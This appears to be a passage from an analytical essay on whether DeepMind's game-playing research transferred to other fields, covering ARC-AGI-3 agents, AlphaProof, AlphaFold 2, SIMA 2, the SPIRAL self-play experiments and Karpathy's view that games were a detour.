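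People were already using this approach on the easier public games. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, Sergey Rodionov's agent scored 99.0% in July for $400. The agent writes a Python model of each game and plans with it. This resembles MuZero's combination of a learned model and search, except that the model is a readable program.

Astra's win at NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, also weakens the complaint about game-specific software. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Astra won on its third attempt, using a harness it had written without human help. In January, Kenny had tried hand-built harnesses with other models, which struggled. However, NetHack is a familiar game, and Astra was allowed to consult outside information, including the game's source code.

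It is less clear whether models get better with practice. The research group Epoch AI has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, and in its early experiments their scores stayed roughly flat. Since Astra's release, the best models have averaged above the median human and have occasionally matched the top human scores. That is a large improvement, but models could achieve it by playing better from the start, without learning any more from one playthrough to the next.

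Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, reports on an October study of Slay the Spire, a popular commercial card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower. At the highest difficulty, the newest models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, struggled badly in the later stages, apparently because they played too safely. So Togelius's proposed test on 100 popular games still looks hard, especially because many of those games run in real time and take far longer than an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle.

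According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet nevertheless said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected, and brought forward his forecast for AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AGI, called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but said the key question was how robust its ability to model new worlds would prove (Marcus, 2026). ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI either. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

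### DeepMind's reply: SIMA 2 and EVE Online

DeepMind has moved towards one agent for many games, as its critics wanted. SIMA 2, introduced in 2025, works from the on-screen image as a player does, follows instructions in ordinary language and acts through a keyboard and mouse. It needs no access to a game's code, so it fits Hassabis's 2016 rule about sensory input better than AlphaStar did. DeepMind has tested SIMA 2 on games excluded from its training, including the Viking survival game ASKA.

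Moufarek and Bolton write that SIMA 2 achieves "human-like play" in games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, but give no success rates for familiar or held-out games. SIMA 2's task is also easier in one respect than ARC-AGI-3, because a person tells it what to do. Its general knowledge comes largely from Gemini, the model it runs on. Any success SIMA 2 has with new games may therefore be better evidence that broad training helps with games than that games produce a broadly capable agent.

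In 2026 DeepMind also began a partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one continuous world since 2003. DeepMind wants agents that learn new skills without forgetting old ones, remember events over long periods, plan weeks or years ahead, and cooperate, compete and negotiate with others. These aims closely match the weaknesses Togelius and others identified.

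The work begins with an offline copy of EVE Online and then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game in which the rules can change. Agents would enter the live EVE Online only when DeepMind considered them mature enough. Moufarek and Bolton's August announcement contained no research results. The only finished product it described was a Gemini-based guide that answers new players' questions.

EVE Online also lacks some of what attracted Hassabis to games. It has no final score comparable to a win at Go, so DeepMind will have to decide what counts as progress. The offline copy makes practice safe, but it removes the thousands of human players whose trade, alliances and wars make the game a hard test of planning and negotiation.

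## What has been carried from games to other problems

DeepMind's work on EVE Online may help with other problems in future. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, is the best place to start looking for evidence that anything from games has already been applied elsewhere.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

AlphaProof combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning algorithm, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). It writes mathematics in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, whereas a language model writing in ordinary English can produce a convincing argument that contains a false step.

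Proving a statement in Lean closely resembles playing a board game. Suppose the statement is that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One possible move is to split the problem into the case where n is even and the case where n is odd. Lean then replaces the original goal with two smaller ones, and AlphaProof wins when no goals remain. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, much as the rules of Go forbid certain moves. AlphaProof searches a tree of possible steps, and each proof that Lean accepts becomes training data for the language model. According to *DeepMind's latest*, the system received a reward for each statement it proved or disproved and a penalty for each step, so a short proof scored better than a long one.

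Practice material is harder to find in mathematics than in Go, because people have written relatively few formal proofs. DeepMind therefore trained a Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary problems into the formal language Lean. Some translations were wrong, but these were still definite statements, so AlphaProof could practise by disproving them. AlphaProof had no opponent that improved as it did, so it needed problems of varying difficulty to keep challenging it. During the competition, it also made up variations of each problem and trained on those until it found a full solution.

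At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, with 21 of those points from AlphaProof. The systems worked under easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

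This is clearly a transfer of method. The work borrowed a specific algorithm, and there is no evidence that a network trained on Go would have helped.

It is less clear how much of the method the next year's system used. Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, using what Hassabis calls "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". In his joint interview with Manyika, Hassabis describes Deep Think as turning each problem into formal language and working on the proof until it is verifiably correct, which sounds like AlphaProof. In a 2025 post to AlphaProof's developers on a Lean community forum, a user said they understood that DeepMind had used Gemini directly that year, without Lean as a checker. This is weak evidence, but Google DeepMind had already tried a Gemini system in 2024 that did not need problems translated into formal language. If the user was right, a general language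 model overtook AlphaProof, AlphaGo's most direct descendant, within a year.

### Did AlphaFold grow out of AlphaGo?

AlphaFold is Hassabis's favourite example of what the game research led to. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and it won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He told the Stanford audience that DeepMind started the project as soon as the team got back from Seoul, and that protein folding felt like a "really analogous problem" to Go (McDowell).

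Predicting a protein's shape resembles playing Go in that both involve searching a huge number of possibilities. A typical protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, more than the number of positions in Go. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, that DeepMind made both searches manageable by using a learned model to guide them. His theory is that this should work in nature because proteins, mountains and planetary orbits have all survived some process of selection, and so should have a structure that a neural network can learn. He is less hopeful about problems such as factoring large numbers, where there may be no pattern to find.

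The published method looks much less like AlphaGo than this suggests. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the version that largely solved the problem. Its network takes a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins, and outputs the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. Training compares those positions with a structure that biologists measured in the laboratory, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. This is supervised learning, in which each example comes with the correct answer. The closest parallel in AlphaGo is the first stage of its training, when it imitated human moves.

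AlphaFold 2 could reach high accuracy from measured structures alone, but DeepMind improved it further with self-distillation. The researchers had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the predictions it was most confident about, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the measured structures. Self-play also turns a system's own output into training data, but the rules of Go determine who won each game. Nobody had measured the structures of the extra proteins, so the researchers had to rely on the network's confidence to choose which predictions to keep.

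AlphaFold 2 has no tree search either. AlphaGo compares many possible sequences of moves, while AlphaFold 2 mostly refines a single structure by repeatedly feeding its output back in as input. Hassabis's description still has some basis, because Jumper and colleagues write that for very hard proteins the network "searches and rearranges" parts of the structure before settling.

AlphaFold 2 was also trained mainly to minimise the distance between its predicted structure and the measured one, whereas Hassabis usually describes the objective as minimising the protein's free energy, which is how physicists explain folding. The system uses an energy calculation only at the end, to tidy up the chemical bonds, and Jumper and colleagues found that this did not improve the accuracy of the overall shape.

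| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice material | Games against itself | Problems translated into Lean | Measured structures, then its own confident predictions |
| Source of feedback | The rules of the game | Lean | Mainly the measured structures |
| Search | Tree of moves | Tree of proof steps | Repeated refinement of one structure |

AlphaFold shared people and a way of working with the game projects. David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar, are co-authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper. DeepMind also had a public contest to aim at again. In CASP, held every two years, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. But Jumper and colleagues trace several of the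 technical ideas to work outside games. They relate the repeated refinement to work in computer vision, and they took one training task, filling in hidden parts of the input, from the language model BERT.

AlphaGo probably gave DeepMind the confidence to attempt protein folding, and some of the people to do it, but contributed little to the algorithm. Moufarek and Bolton credit "the spirit of exploration that succeeded in games", which is about right. Their next claim, that AlphaFold "applied these foundations", is too strong if "foundations" means self-play and tree search.

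Hassabis's other examples are even more loosely connected to AlphaGo. In his tenth-anniversary essay, he compares AlphaGo's search for a good move to the search for better algorithms by AlphaEvolve, a coding agent. He also includes an "AI co-scientist" whose agents debate hypotheses. The comparison is so broad that almost any program that tries many options and keeps the best one would resemble AlphaGo.

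DeepMind also picked these examples after it knew which projects had worked. A list of successes doesn't show how often researchers tried AlphaGo's methods on another problem and gave up, or whether AlphaFold would have appeared without the Go project. AlphaProof is the most convincing example because an identifiable part of it came from AlphaZero, but the medal doesn't show how much that part contributed. Measuring its contribution would require comparing AlphaProof with a similar system that learned in another way.

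### Can a trained player use its skill elsewhere?

In DeepMind's announcement of its StarCraft II project, *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, Vinyals (2016) called the game "a useful bridge to the messiness of the real-world". He wrote that an agent needed memory, long-term planning and the ability to change a plan when new information arrives to play well, and that these skills "could ultimately transfer to real-world tasks".

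AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level three years later, but DeepMind's recent accounts of its history describe no use of AlphaStar's skills outside StarCraft. Hassabis's anniversary essay, which is mainly about AlphaGo's influence, does not mention AlphaStar. Moufarek and Bolton mention the Grandmaster result but nothing that followed from it. Ten years after AlphaGo, they still write that the tasks DeepMind now sets its game-playing agents "may one day transfer to solving problems in the real world".

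Better evidence for transfer of skill comes from language models that play games as an extra stage of training. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move and receiving +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game.

Some of these games favour one side, so the researchers measured each result against what that side usually got:

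A = R − b

The correction subtracts b, a running average of results for that role in that game, from the result R. If the first player has been averaging 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win, scored as 1, counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning, and after about 200 training steps they were producing empty "thoughts".

The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, that had played no part in the training. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with four billion parameters:

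| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 34.0 |
| Imitating 25,000 expert games | 39.7 |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |

Copying the games of a stronger model produced a little over half of the improvement that self-play did, so self-play added something, but much of the benefit was available without it. Training against fixed opponents also did worse than self-play. The researchers found examples of the model using habits from the games in mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

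The size of the gain depends heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved by only 2.0 points. Qwen3-4B-Base had no such training, so the games may partly have taught it to use abilities it had already picked up from text. But Liu and colleagues report that a DeepSeek model already trained to reason also improved, which suggests this isn't the whole explanation.

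Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, found something similar with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes in images as well as text. They trained it on two tasks. In the first, a two-player version of Snake, the model named the best and worst next moves from an image of the board. In the second, Rotation, it judged whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees between two views. The model then did better on visual mathematics problems. Its average gain on three benchmarks was larger than that of MM-Eureka, a model that other researchers had trained directly on mathematics.

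The gains also differed by game, with Snake helping more with coordinates and Rotation more with angles and lengths. One would expect this if the model had learned something specific from each. As Xie and colleagues say, the model saw no worked solutions or equations in training, but it was not learning from play alone, because the instructions that came with the games contained some mathematics. The instructions for Snake suggested finding the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances, the number of squares across plus the number up or down. Xie and colleagues found that these instructions helped with the later mathematics.

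Xie and colleagues also tried the model on seven Atari games it had not trained on. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of the 998 extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man. Its Breakout score fell from 9 to 0, and its Pong score did not improve.

These experiments are small but give real evidence that skill transfers. They show this only in models that had already learned from a huge amount of text or images.

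### Was game research a detour?

That order of events is central to the objection from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was part of OpenAI in its early years. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the turn to Atari and other games had been "a misstep" that OpenAI had made too. He had always doubted that games would lead to AGI. He wanted a system more like an accountant, which would do knowledge work in the real digital world, and "just didn't see how games add up to it".

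Karpathy's own alternative failed as well. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, as happened to DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. He told Patel that today's computer-using agents succeed because companies build them on language models that already have useful representations of the world, and that "you have to get the language model first."

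His argument is more about trying to build agents too early than about games. An agent meant to do an accountant's work would have run into the same limit as an Atari agent if it had also started from nothing.

Karpathy also rejects the biological argument that Hassabis made at Oxford. He pointed out that a newborn zebra runs within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error. He thinks animals get most of their abilities from evolution, and that people use reinforcement learning mainly for physical skills such as throwing and little for solving problems. He sees training on internet text as a crude substitute for evolution, giving a model a starting point from which reinforcement learning becomes practical. He offered this as a rough view, and neuroscientists would dispute parts of it, but the experiments on language models fit it well.

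Hassabis now accepts some of this. He told the Stanford audience that his only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was probably how well transformers, the networks behind today's language models, handled language. He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting in the world or in a simulation. He suspects that language contains more grounding than linguists thought, and that people supply a little more when they rate a model's answers during training (McDowell). He told Fridman that five or ten years earlier he would have said a system probably had to act, at least in simulation, to understand physics, such as why a glass pushed off a table might shatter, but that watching now seems to be enough.

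That weakens his 2016 argument about grounding, but it doesn't show that DeepMind chose badly in 2010. The transformer was not invented until 2017, and by Hassabis's account almost nobody had used reinforcement learning on anything bigger than toy problems. DeepMind was a small company with a couple of million dollars, enough to try Atari, though the money was running out while the Pong agent was still losing.

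Hassabis answers the charge that games were a detour by saying that AGI will need both lines of work, with foundation models as the base and AlphaGo's search and planning on top. He told Manyika that whether larger models alone will be enough is an open question, and that he wouldn't be surprised if AGI needed a few more breakthroughs as big as the transformer or deep reinforcement learning. He also writes that the latest Gemini models already use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero (Hassabis), but he doesn't name them, so outsiders can't easily judge how much they contribute.

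SPIRAL shows why the credit is hard to divide. Its basic learning rule, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, before DeepMind existed. But its software runs many games in parallel and sends the results to a central learner, following a design that DeepMind researchers published in 2018 and tested on Atari games and 3D mazes. Some of the techniques for training language models by reinforcement learning therefore came from game research, though the models' general knowledge did not.

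### Problems without a score

Most work also lacks the clear win or loss of a game, as Karpathy's example of an accountant illustrates. Moufarek and Bolton concede that "the real world doesn't come with scores and rule books". They give this as the reason DeepMind moved from agents that maximise a score to agents such as SIMA 2, which follow a person's instructions.

Researchers can sometimes build a score, as DeepMind did with Lean. But someone has to translate the problem faithfully, since Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. AlphaProof's penalty for each step rewards short proofs, but shortness is only a rough measure of elegance.

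In the sciences, scoring an answer can take years. DeepMind's AI co-scientist reached the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance as researchers at Imperial College London, who had spent years developing it and testing it in experiments. The co-scientist's answer could be checked only because the researchers had already done that work. A system can't learn from millions of attempts, as it can in a game, if each result takes that long.

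Another possibility is to practise on scored tasks and hope that the skill carries over to unscored ones. The SPIRAL results are encouraging, but all eight benchmarks have answer keys, so they show skill moving from one kind of scored problem to another. SPIRAL's negotiation game is also zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. In many real negotiations both sides can gain, and they may disagree for years about whether the deal was good.
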